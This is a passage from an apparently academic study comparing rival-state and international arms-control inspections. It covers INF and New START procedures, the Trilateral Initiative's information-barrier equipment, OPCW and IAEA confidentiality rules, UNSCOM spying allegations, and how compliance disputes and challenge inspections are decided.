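Washington took much the same precautions against Soviet officers as against international staff, so its escorts and counterintelligence checks don't show that it particularly distrusted the latter. Soviet inspectors were constantly escorted, and the On-Site Inspection Agency had a deputy for counterintelligence. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also have nearly identical rules on photographs. Neither allows inspectors to use the camera themselves, even though INF inspectors are a rival's officers and Convention inspectors are international employees.

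The INF Treaty also gave the same inspectors different rights at different sites. They could take their own measurements at a working missile base, but at a former base, which the host might be using for something unrelated, the host took the measurements at their request. If a large object there was shrouded, the host could prove that it was not a banned missile by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. The inspectors came from the same rival government in both cases, so the difference must have come from what else the site might contain.

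In the United States, IAEA inspectors could take environmental samples at civil plants but not at weapons plants.

Still, Soviet officers could enter American missile bases, while the national security exclusion lets Washington keep the IAEA out of such places entirely. The different purposes of the inspections explain much of the difference in access. INF inspectors had to go where the missiles were to check a limit on them. The IAEA has no limit on American weapons to check, so finding weapons plutonium at an American weapons plant would not reveal a violation. Brill's letter described IAEA inspections in the United States largely as a way for the agency to improve the methods it used elsewhere.

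Washington thus gave its rivals access to sites that were more secret, but few means of investigating them. International staff could question people, read records and take samples, but mostly at less sensitive sites. Concern about who the inspectors were affected some rules, such as the American ban on IAEA inspectors from countries listed as sponsors of terrorism, but the site and the purpose of the visit seem to have mattered more in limiting what inspectors could see.

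### Keeping weapon designs from international inspectors

With nuclear warheads, an inspector's nationality matters even if nobody suspects the inspector of spying, because Article I of the NPT bans helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. The United States therefore could not let an Argentine or Japanese IAEA inspector take measurements that revealed a warhead's design.

Ordinary IAEA methods would reveal a great deal about a weapon component. Inspectors normally measure all of a material's nuclear properties and take samples to identify its impurities precisely. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001) points out that the United States and Russia could not even declare these properties for a weapon component without breaking Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their own secrecy laws. Shea headed the IAEA office that worked on this problem with the two governments.

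Because of Article I, an international inspectorate could not gain access to warhead components simply by hiring trustworthy people. It needed a way to check an object without learning its secret properties. Article I does not explain all the secrecy, since Washington and Moscow also hid warhead designs from each other.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. Both governments had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and they considered letting the IAEA confirm that the surplus never returned to weapons. The project followed a Russian proposal, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021). A working group from the three parties normally met five times a year.

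Without a new method, the United States and Russia would have had to convert the material to an unclassified form before the IAEA could inspect it, which might have taken decades. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes the options the group considered, which ranged from inspecting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment technicians removed them from their missiles. The parties chose to include secret weapon components in the inspections but not to verify that these came from warheads. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

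The group also decided informally that the system had to catch a diversion of about one per cent of the monitored stock. In 2000 each country agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and the IAEA expected to monitor most of it. One per cent of 34 tonnes is 340 kilograms, enough for dozens of weapons. IAEA safeguards aim to keep a country without nuclear weapons from making even one. The group accepted a looser standard because both countries already had thousands of warheads.

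### How an information barrier works

The group examined every measurement method it could think of and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. It therefore turned to an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. For each container of plutonium, the equipment answered three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
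2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more than an agreed minimum amount?

A gamma-ray detector dealt with the first two. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so the detector could identify plutonium and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The group treated plutonium as weapons-grade if it had less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.

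To find the mass, the equipment also counted neutrons. Atoms of plutonium-240 split on their own, often releasing several neutrons at once, and the number of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present. If m is the mass of plutonium-240 and r is its ratio to plutonium-239, the total mass M is roughly

M ≈ m(1 + 1/r)

For example, 230 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.07 to plutonium-239 implies about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium in total. The exact mass and ratio could help someone copy a weapon, so they had to stay behind the barrier. A computer inside compared them with the agreed limits and lit a green light if they met the limits or a red light if they did not.

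The host needs to know that such a device cannot leak secrets, which experts call certification. The inspectors need to know that its lights are accurate, which experts call authentication, because a dishonest host could build a machine that always showed green. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG Authentication Features*, call these demands "seemingly contradictory", because anything an inspector might examine to check the machine could also reveal a secret.

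Who supplied the equipment therefore mattered. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA brought its own, the host would test it by undisclosed methods and might reject it without giving a reason, or even refuse to return it. Shea wrote in 2001 that the instruments would have to come from the country that used them, and called authentication the IAEA's hardest remaining task. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. They also planned to give the IAEA plutonium samples with known properties, some that should pass and some that should fail.

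### The test at Sarov

American, Russian and IAEA experts took part in the initial design of one such machine, the AVNG. The United States paid for it, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). The machine filled a shielded room. Russian staff demonstrated the complete system over three days in June 2009 (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, *AVNG System Demonstration*, 2010).

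The machine had two modes. In open mode, which was for unclassified plutonium, a screen displayed the full measurements so that observers could check them. In secure mode it showed only the lights. Grooves cut into a container told the machine that the contents were unclassified. The correct answers for the objects in the test were:

| Object | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Mass | Plutonium? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
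|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Plutonium source | 0.07 | 1 kg | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plutonium source | 0.07 | 3.5 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plutonium source | 0.25 | 1 kg | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation with other radioactive materials | None | None | No | No | No |

The lights were correct every time. On the last day, the staff measured the source with a ratio of 0.25 in open mode, filled in the groove on its container and measured it again in secure mode, as if it were secret. This was a useful check on honesty because observers could compare the lights with measurements they had just seen. The staff then opened a door to the electronics, cut the power and pressed the emergency button. Each time, the machine shut down as designed.

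The American observers followed the measurements by telephone from a conference room outside the secure area and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and chose which source would be measured next. Russia kept the American experts out of the room even when the plutonium was unclassified, because it had more reason to protect the laboratory than the samples.

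The test left some doubts. The laboratory had also made a source exactly on both limits, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, but the runs that Kondratov and colleagues describe did not include it or a real weapon component. The audience was American and Russian, so the IAEA would still have had to satisfy itself that the machine had not been rigged.

### Why the governments never used the system

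By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. In September 2002 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA declared that the working group had fulfilled its task. Shea later wrote in a conference abstract that the new American and Russian administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In their joint statement, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), the three officials told experts to begin discussing further cooperation "without delay", but Mayhew found that no three-way meetings followed.

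Politics seems to have been the main cause. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less enthusiastic than Yeltsin's had been. The 2000 plutonium agreement had also drawn attention away from the initiative. A different American team negotiated that agreement with Russia, and the IAEA learned of the talks only when they were nearly over.

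But the system was not ready in 2002 either. The working group had found no technical problem that would rule out IAEA inspections, and it had nearly finished a model agreement under which neither country could take its plutonium back for weapons. It had also chosen storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina for the first inspections. But it had developed the method only for plutonium, and nobody had assembled the complete AVNG. The parties had not agreed on how to pay for inspections, which would cost $10 million a year by one unofficial estimate, or on when the IAEA could stop monitoring material. Mayhew thinks they could probably have settled these matters with more time.

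None of these accounts says that either government gave up because it preferred rival inspectors. American and Russian laboratories kept working on the barrier without the IAEA, but their governments did not use it with each other either.

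## Controlling what inspectors learn and pass on

Even in a tightly limited inspection, inspectors learn something that the host would rather keep private. A host that admits a rival's inspectors accepts the risk that the rival will learn too much and use it in a war. International inspection is meant to prevent this, but it carries a greater risk that an employee of the international secretariat will leak secrets to a government, or that an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, will steal the secretariat's files.

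### What rival inspectors could report

The INF Treaty barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without the express permission of the inspecting side, even after their assignments had ended. An American officer therefore needed Washington's permission, but not Moscow's, to describe a Soviet base to a journalist or an ally. Moscow also could not object to the officer reporting to Washington, because the visit was meant to inform the American government.

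The host therefore had to protect its secrets beforehand, through the limits on what the team could see and measure. Once the team left, the host depended on its rival to keep the findings from other countries. Each government had some reason to do so, because the other held similar information about its bases. Each could also discipline its own officers if they talked.

### Confidentiality at the OPCW and the IAEA

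International inspectorates promise to keep a host's secrets from other governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids OPCW staff to tell any state, organisation or person outside the secretariat what they learn about a member state. An American chemist who inspects a Russian factory, for example, must not share the details with the US government or the press.

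Information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the convention. The OPCW (2017) policy on confidentiality has three levels:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished production methods |
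| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples and their analysis, site photographs, customer lists |

A state chooses the confidentiality level for information it supplies, and the Director-General has the final say on the level for information the secretariat produces. Staff may see only what their work requires. A state must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its confidential information, and for inspectors the designation procedure serves as this notice.

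The OPCW also tries to hold fewer secrets. A plant's drawings and photographs can stay locked up at the plant, and the secretariat stores other information, where possible, in a form that does not identify the facility. If inspectors come across a secret unrelated to chemical weapons, they are not allowed to record it.

Member governments still receive some confidential information because they need to judge whether other members are complying. The OPCW routinely gives them each member's declarations and general reports on inspection results. A state cannot prevent this by giving its information a high classification. Each government must protect what it receives, so the secrecy of a declaration depends partly on the least careful member.

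If the accused state in a challenge inspection admits the accuser's observer, that person may learn confidential information while representing a foreign government. The policy makes that government responsible for protecting the information and for ensuring that it can punish the observer for leaking it.

The IAEA likewise may not pass its findings to an individual government. The Additional Protocol also requires rules on staff conduct and on breaches of confidentiality. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically.

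### Punishing a breach

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there is enough evidence of a breach of confidentiality or if a member state alleges one. Serving staff face disciplinary action. For former staff, the penalties are a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of benefits such as provident fund money. These penalties would hardly deter someone a government had paid to spy.

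Prosecution is harder because OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official work. The Director-General can waive it after a serious breach, but only if the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage. A member state must then bring the case in its own courts. An expert group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission discussed this problem in 1995, but the policy still leaves each state to decide, case by case, whether its law applies. If an inspector leaks secrets to his own government and then goes home, that government is unlikely to prosecute him.

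American senators saw that the waiver was important. Condition 16, which they had agreed on before the 1997 vote, strengthened the provision for cases in which an OPCW employee betrayed confidential American information, according to the Congressional Record.

The convention exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. A dispute between a member and the organisation goes to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission first tries to mediate, and if that fails it can only recommend further action. It can give a binding ruling in a dispute between two states only if both agree. Under the INF Treaty, a host had the cruder remedy of retaliating against the other side's inspectors.

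In May 2019, a website published an unofficial engineering assessment, leaked from inside the OPCW, of two cylinders found at Douma in Syria, the site of an alleged chemical attack. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that the assessment's author, called Inspector A, had ignored an order not to contact outsiders and had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. It also found that a colleague, Inspector B, had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after leaving the organisation.

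The Director-General appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and examined emails and the USB drive. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW announced more training and a review of its rules. Inspector B had challenged the official findings on Douma, so the organisation was investigating one of its critics. But the evidence from the USB drive did not depend on who was right about the attack.

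Nobody showed that either man had leaked to a government. Such a leak might be harder to discover, because an intelligence service would have no reason to put the document on a website.

### Seconded inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM also helped the IAEA dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Its mandate was international, but almost all its experts were seconded inspectors, lent and paid by governments.

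UNSCOM had no regular budget, partly because many people expected it to finish within a year. Ewen Buchanan, who joined in 1995 and later handled public information for its successor, described the arrangements in a Yale-UN Oral History interview (2001). The British Foreign Office recruited him and paid his salary. The United Nations paid support staff, such as secretaries and accountants, and gave visiting inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Germany provided helicopters, Britain computers, France protective suits and the United States laboratory equipment.

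Hundreds of experts, mainly from ten countries, joined inspections for two weeks or more at a time. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) explains that they had the legal status of international civil servants during a mission and were told not to take instructions from any government. But Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, thought national interests influenced many of them, "if only unconsciously".

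The commission also depended on governments for satellite photographs and defectors' reports to tell it where to look, because Iraq's declarations were incomplete and misleading. American satellite pictures were so secret that UNSCOM could show them only to its leaders and chief inspectors and could not keep copies. The United States therefore lent the commission a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM told Washington which places it wanted to photograph and received the developed film for its own analysts.

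By 1996 those analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections, so UNSCOM relied less on tips from governments. But Washington still learned from the U-2 requests which places interested the inspectors. Other governments gained information too. Scott Ritter, a former American intelligence officer who became a chief inspector, took U-2 photographs to Israel with the permission of UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus. A journalist in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) said that Israeli analysts helped interpret the photographs and got access to American imagery in return.

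In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and revealed how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. The Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, was also running the concealment. To find the weapons, UNSCOM had to follow Saddam's guards, and anything it learned about their movements could help someone attack him.

The inspectors began to listen to the guards' radios and mobile phones. At first they carried Israeli scanners in backpacks, according to Time magazine's account from January 1999. They worried that Iraqis would search them, and British analysts grew tired of thousands of hours of recordings, 99 per cent of them useless. In March 1998 American military intelligence officers entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and installed hidden devices that worked without an operator. The devices sent the signals by satellite to the National Security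 Agency in Maryland, where computers searched them for key words, so American intelligence received the recordings before UNSCOM did.

### The spying reports of 1999

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991. On 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to study Saddam's security services. Their sources were in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. The newspapers said the information had helped the United States choose targets.

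According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed part of this. It said it had supplied photographs and installed the listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, and that UN resolutions called for such help. Officials said they had passed the intercepts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and had kept the rest. They blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard both its leader and its weapons. Other officials told Time that the recordings could help identify bombing targets, but had been only moderately useful.

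On 2 March the Washington Post published a more damaging report. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment that let UNSCOM view the feeds from its cameras at Iraqi factories from its Baghdad headquarters. The Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation, unlike the radio interception, took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House and the State Department declined to comment. Annan, Butler and Ekeus denied knowing about the operation, and Ekeus later called it "a fatal lack of judgment".

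The evidence for these claims varies. The United States acknowledged that it had intercepted radio messages and kept some of the results. The story of the hidden antennas came from unnamed American officials, and Washington neither confirmed nor denied it. Ritter also claimed that bombs had hit rooms in a barracks that only his team could have identified. Butler strongly doubted this, because the Pentagon had many other sources. Buchanan said in 2001 that he did not know how much of the spying story was true.

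Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, before the reports appeared, so they did not cause the end of its access. David Kay, who had led early inspections in Iraq, blamed Iraqi obstruction for undermining the commission, though he thought Ritter's disclosures had effectively ended it. The reports at least gave Iraq and its supporters on the Security Council a strong argument against letting UNSCOM return.

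### The switch to UN employees

A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. Although 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, it recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* compares the two bodies:

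| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | National governments | United Nations, on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, on the job for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Field work and analysis | Same experts | Separate divisions |

The inspectorate lost some expertise in the change. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and put more emphasis on recruiting from different regions. Few people have made chemical or biological weapons on a large scale, and they come from a handful of countries. When inspections resumed in late 2002, UNMOVIC's field teams and its report writers competed for the same experienced people.

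Secondment had not guaranteed expertise either. Governments sent many of their best people in the early years and less experienced ones later. Inspectors often could not return for follow-up visits, so their replacements had to get to know the sites and the Iraqi staff. UNMOVIC trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries, whom it could call up on short contracts. It also had more than two years to prepare, whereas UNSCOM had begun inspecting almost immediately, so some of the difference in training came from the extra time rather than the new contracts.

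UN contracts made the inspectors less dependent on their governments but did not rule out spying. An expert who expects to return to a national weapons laboratory may also want to please that future employer. UNMOVIC's main argument against seconded staff was that people would doubt their loyalty, however well qualified they were. It found that a wide mix of nationalities made it harder for Iraq to accuse every team of serving a hidden agenda.

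The new contracts would not have prevented the worst of the alleged spying. If American technicians hid antennas in equipment that Washington had supplied, the better remedy was for the inspectorate to buy and check its own. UNMOVIC bought most of its equipment, but governments still lent it a few specialised items, such as ground-penetrating radar, and it continued to use their intelligence. It inspected Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003, too short to show whether the reforms would have kept spies out.

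### What governments gain from inspectors of their own nationality

Like the United States, other great powers wanted their own people in UNSCOM. France, Britain and Russia sent intelligence and weapons experts, according to Time, and one of the Russians was a senior KGB officer who had served in New York. China began to offer experts after Butler took over in 1997. These governments may have wanted to help or watch the Americans as well as learn about Iraq.

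Ekeus acknowledged that inspectors might take some information home to their governments. Buchanan called this "impossible to police". An engineer who spends a few weeks in a foreign missile factory may be able to tell colleagues which of their assumptions about it are wrong, even without stealing a document.

In the 1997 Senate debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention, supporters cited better intelligence as a reason to join. One quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt's testimony that inspections would "enhance our ability to know more about what is going on".

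An American OPCW inspector who privately briefed Washington would break the convention's secrecy rules. But governments can gain information legally from the declarations that all members receive. The Congressional Record quotes the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, who expected declarations of chemical exports to expose countries buying small amounts from many suppliers. Zumwalt's argument therefore does not prove that Washington planned to use OPCW inspectors as spies.

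A great power may judge an international inspectorate partly by what it can learn from the inspectors. When it hosts inspections itself, it then has to worry that inspectors from other countries will pass what they learn to their own governments.

### The Russian operation against the OPCW

A secretariat's files attract spies because they hold many countries' secrets in one place. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation against the OPCW by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four Russians had arrived in the Netherlands three days earlier. The Dutch caught them with spying equipment at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, as Reuters reported in The Moscow Times' *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018).

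At the time, the OPCW was working to identify the substance used that March to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Britain had accused Russia, an OPCW member, of the attack, so Russia had an interest in the results.

An American grand jury later indicted seven GRU officers for a wider hacking campaign, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. CyberScoop's *Justice Department charges 7 Russian intelligence officers* reports that, according to the indictment, the men in The Hague travelled on Russian diplomatic passports. That week, a Russian Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied a broader British accusation about GRU hacking.

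The team was caught with its equipment, which is strong evidence that it tried to enter the OPCW's networks. The indictment is an accusation, and the US Department of Justice's *US Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers* describes only an attempt, not a successful theft.

Secrets can also leak from the laboratories that work for an inspectorate. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a commentary on the Douma dispute, says that Russia secretly obtained a report by the Swiss laboratory at Spiez on the Skripal samples, and that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov quoted it at a news conference. Lavrov's remarks were public, but it is less certain how Russia got its information.

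Rival inspection has the same weakness, since foreign hackers also attack government computers. But Washington and Moscow could protect their inspection files with their own counterintelligence services. The OPCW had to rely on its Dutch hosts, who had British help. That October, the OPCW (2018) said that the host country was in charge of protecting its headquarters. A state in conflict with NATO might not trust that arrangement.

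### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking secrets to Iran's enemies. In June 2025 Iranian state media said documents taken from Israel showed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June and killed more scientists. Later that month Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency.

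The attacks and the vote are established facts, but they do not show that the IAEA was Israel's source. Israel had other ways to identify the scientists. In 2018 its agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Iranian scientists' names appear in published research. Iran also complained that a critical IAEA report had given Israel a pretext to attack, but that is an accusation of bias rather than leaking.

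Iran accused the IAEA of failing to keep secrets, but the agency also had a complaint against Iran. In May 2025 it reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

Foreign governments can also learn much about Iran's programme without a leak. The IAEA regularly reports to member states on Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the activity at its main plants. Iran's enemies could combine these reports with their own intelligence, so an attack on an inspected site would be weak evidence that an inspector had leaked information.

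## Deciding who can declare a violation

If inspectors find three more missiles at a depot than the host declared, somebody has to decide whether the extra missiles are a breach of the treaty, a clerical mistake or something the host can explain. Under the missile treaties, each government decided for itself. At the OPCW and the IAEA, the staff report to bodies of member governments, which can vote against the accused state.

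### Joint commissions under the missile treaties

INF inspectors did not accuse anyone of violations. The treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, required their reports to be "factual". A report gave the type of inspection, the site, any measurements, and the number of missiles, launchers and other treaty items the team saw. The resident inspectors at Votkinsk reported once a month how many vehicles had left the plant with large missiles. The two sides had to clear up ambiguities in a report "when possible", and the protocol left the rest to their governments.

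Officials at home then decided whether to complain. They could take a complaint to the Special Verification Commission, a forum of the treaty's parties that met whenever one of them asked. Its task was to "resolve questions relating to compliance", but the treaty provided for neither voting nor an outside judge, so the commission could settle a question only if the governments agreed.

This worked for practical matters. In December 1988, for example, the two sides signed an agreed statement on inspection procedures at Votkinsk. After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission helped arrange how its successor states would take part in the treaty.

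START and New START had similar commissions. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the United States used the New START commission to question Russia's conduct even while certifying that Russia was complying. Russia also raised questions, and neither side published the outcome of a 2018 session. This secrecy let a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment, but it also kept other countries from learning whether a complaint had merit. A party could stop the process by staying away, as Russia did in November 2022.

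A government that remained dissatisfied could withdraw from the INF Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it alone decided whether they had.

### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

The most serious INF dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised it with Russia from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A timeline by NTI (2019), an American security organisation, records that Washington accused Russia in July 2014 of developing a banned missile, and that Moscow responded on 28 July by accusing the United States of breaking the treaty with its Mk-41 launchers. Washington planned to use these launchers for missile defence in Europe, but on ships they also fire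 cruise missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia also complained about American drones.

The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016 at Washington's request. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reported that it was the first session in 13 years. Both sides presented their complaints and made no progress. A second session in 2017 did not settle the matter either, and by late 2018 American officials counted about 30 high-level discussions of the missile in five years.

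Part of the disagreement was technical. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. It also let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 the American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, said Russia had exploited this exception by firing the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then shorter distances from a mobile one. He said the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

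Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not reveal the range.

A neutral team might have settled the question by measuring the fuel tank, examining the engine and comparing the results with records of the test flights. This would have required Russia to open the missile and the United States to release secret intelligence, but the treaty gave nobody the power to demand either. NATO governments publicly supported the American charge in December 2018, but countries outside the alliance had no independent finding to rely on.

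The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, after talks in Geneva had failed, and left on 2 August. The dispute shows that a joint commission cannot resolve a serious accusation when the accused government denies it. It reveals little about what rival inspectors can find, because inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001.

### Votes in the international organisations

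The IAEA's inspectors report to the Director General, who takes suspected breaches to the 35 governments on the Board. The Board can declare that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report the breach to the UN Security Council. At the OPCW, the Executive Council can demand that a state correct a breach, and the Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend the state's rights.

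| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a compliance question under INF or New START | The parties | Agreement of all |
| Find a breach of a safeguards agreement | IAEA Board, 35 members | Majority of votes cast |
| Demand that a state correct a breach | OPCW Executive Council, 41 members | 28 |
| Suspend a state's rights | OPCW Conference, all members | Two-thirds of votes cast |
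| Stop a challenge inspection | OPCW Executive Council | 31 |

The IAEA Board used its power against Iran in 2025. On 31 May the agency reported that Iran had still not credibly explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Iran called the decision political and said it would open another enrichment plant, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

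No great power has a veto in these bodies, but the members may choose to be lenient. The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stocks. The Conference had expected this, and in December 2011 it voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let late destruction continue under extra reporting rules. Nobody disputed that the two countries had failed to meet an obligation, but the members decided not to treat the failure as a violation.

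### The political cost of an accusation

A great power can answer a rival's accusation with one of its own, as Russia did over the Mk-41 within the same month. Other governments expect rivals to accuse each other and may discount both claims. The accused can also bargain, for instance by offering more information about one missile if the rival drops its complaint about another. Neither side can impose a formal penalty on the other until one of them leaves the treaty.

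An international finding is harder for an accused state to counter or bargain away than a rival's accusation. A secretariat has no missiles or chemical weapons for the state to complain about in return, and it may not trade a finding for a concession. The state can dispute the evidence or attack the staff's honesty, but if enough members believe the report, they can penalize the state over its objection. A great power that expects to be accused therefore has some reason to prefer an accuser it can bargain with.

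This reason is weaker for the five permanent members of the Security Council than for other states, because each can veto UN sanctions against itself. A vote against Russia at the IAEA also had little practical effect. On 3 March 2022, after Russian forces had seized the Chernobyl nuclear site in Ukraine, the agency's Board of Governors deplored Russia's actions by 26 votes to 2. Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant the next day.

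A rival's accusation can do more damage to the treaty itself than an international body's finding. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile ended the INF Treaty, while Russia has stayed in the OPCW through years of adverse votes. The cases differ somewhat, because the OPCW's formal findings of guilt concerned Russia's ally Syria. When the OPCW investigated the Skripal poisoning, it confirmed the type of poison but did not name a culprit.

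### Requesting or blocking a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an OPCW member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons does not need majority support to have the site inspected. It sends a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, which must name the accused state, describe the suspected breach and give the information behind the suspicion.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three-quarters of all its members must agree. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. With 41 members, the Council needs 31 votes, so any 11 members can prevent it from stopping the inspection by declining to vote against the inspection.

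The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, has the opposite rule. An inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so an accused state with many friends could block it much more easily.

An accused state that cannot block an OPCW inspection can still delay it. If it objects to the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, it can propose a wider one and take the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The state and the inspectors may then negotiate for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the state's boundary becomes final, but it must let the inspectors into the area the accuser named within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Since the state learns the location at least 12 hours before they land, it may have five days to prepare. Under the INF Treaty, the host had nine hours to get inspectors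 to the site they had chosen.

Inspectors can use the delay to watch the exits, check departing lorries and take soil and air samples just outside the boundary. A host would struggle to remove tonnes of nerve agent unseen. But inspectors are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so an employee could drive away with the records.

The team reports what it found, and the Council decides whether the state has broken the convention. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused the procedure and, if so, may make the accuser pay for the inspection.

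No OPCW member had requested a challenge inspection by 2020, when Greengarden called the procedure "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and there is no public record of one since. The OPCW has therefore never used the power that most clearly sets it apart from a body that only checks declared sites. Institutions run most of the challenge mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues counted, but as this example shows, the count reveals little about how often those mechanisms are used.

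Greengarden argued that the United States, Britain and France should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, they bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. One of the sites was a research centre at Barzah, which OPCW teams had inspected twice in 2017 without finding a violation. Syria had known about the first of those inspections more than five weeks in advance, so it had plenty of time to hide evidence. A challenge inspection would have given it a few days at most.

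Governments have other reasons not to request an inspection. The evidence in a request may reveal how an intelligence service obtained it, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused may look innocent. An accuser with a large air force or the power to impose sanctions may also see no need to wait for the OPCW.

### The power to name those responsible

The OPCW can investigate the use of chemical weapons separately from a challenge inspection. Until 2018 it could say whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020).

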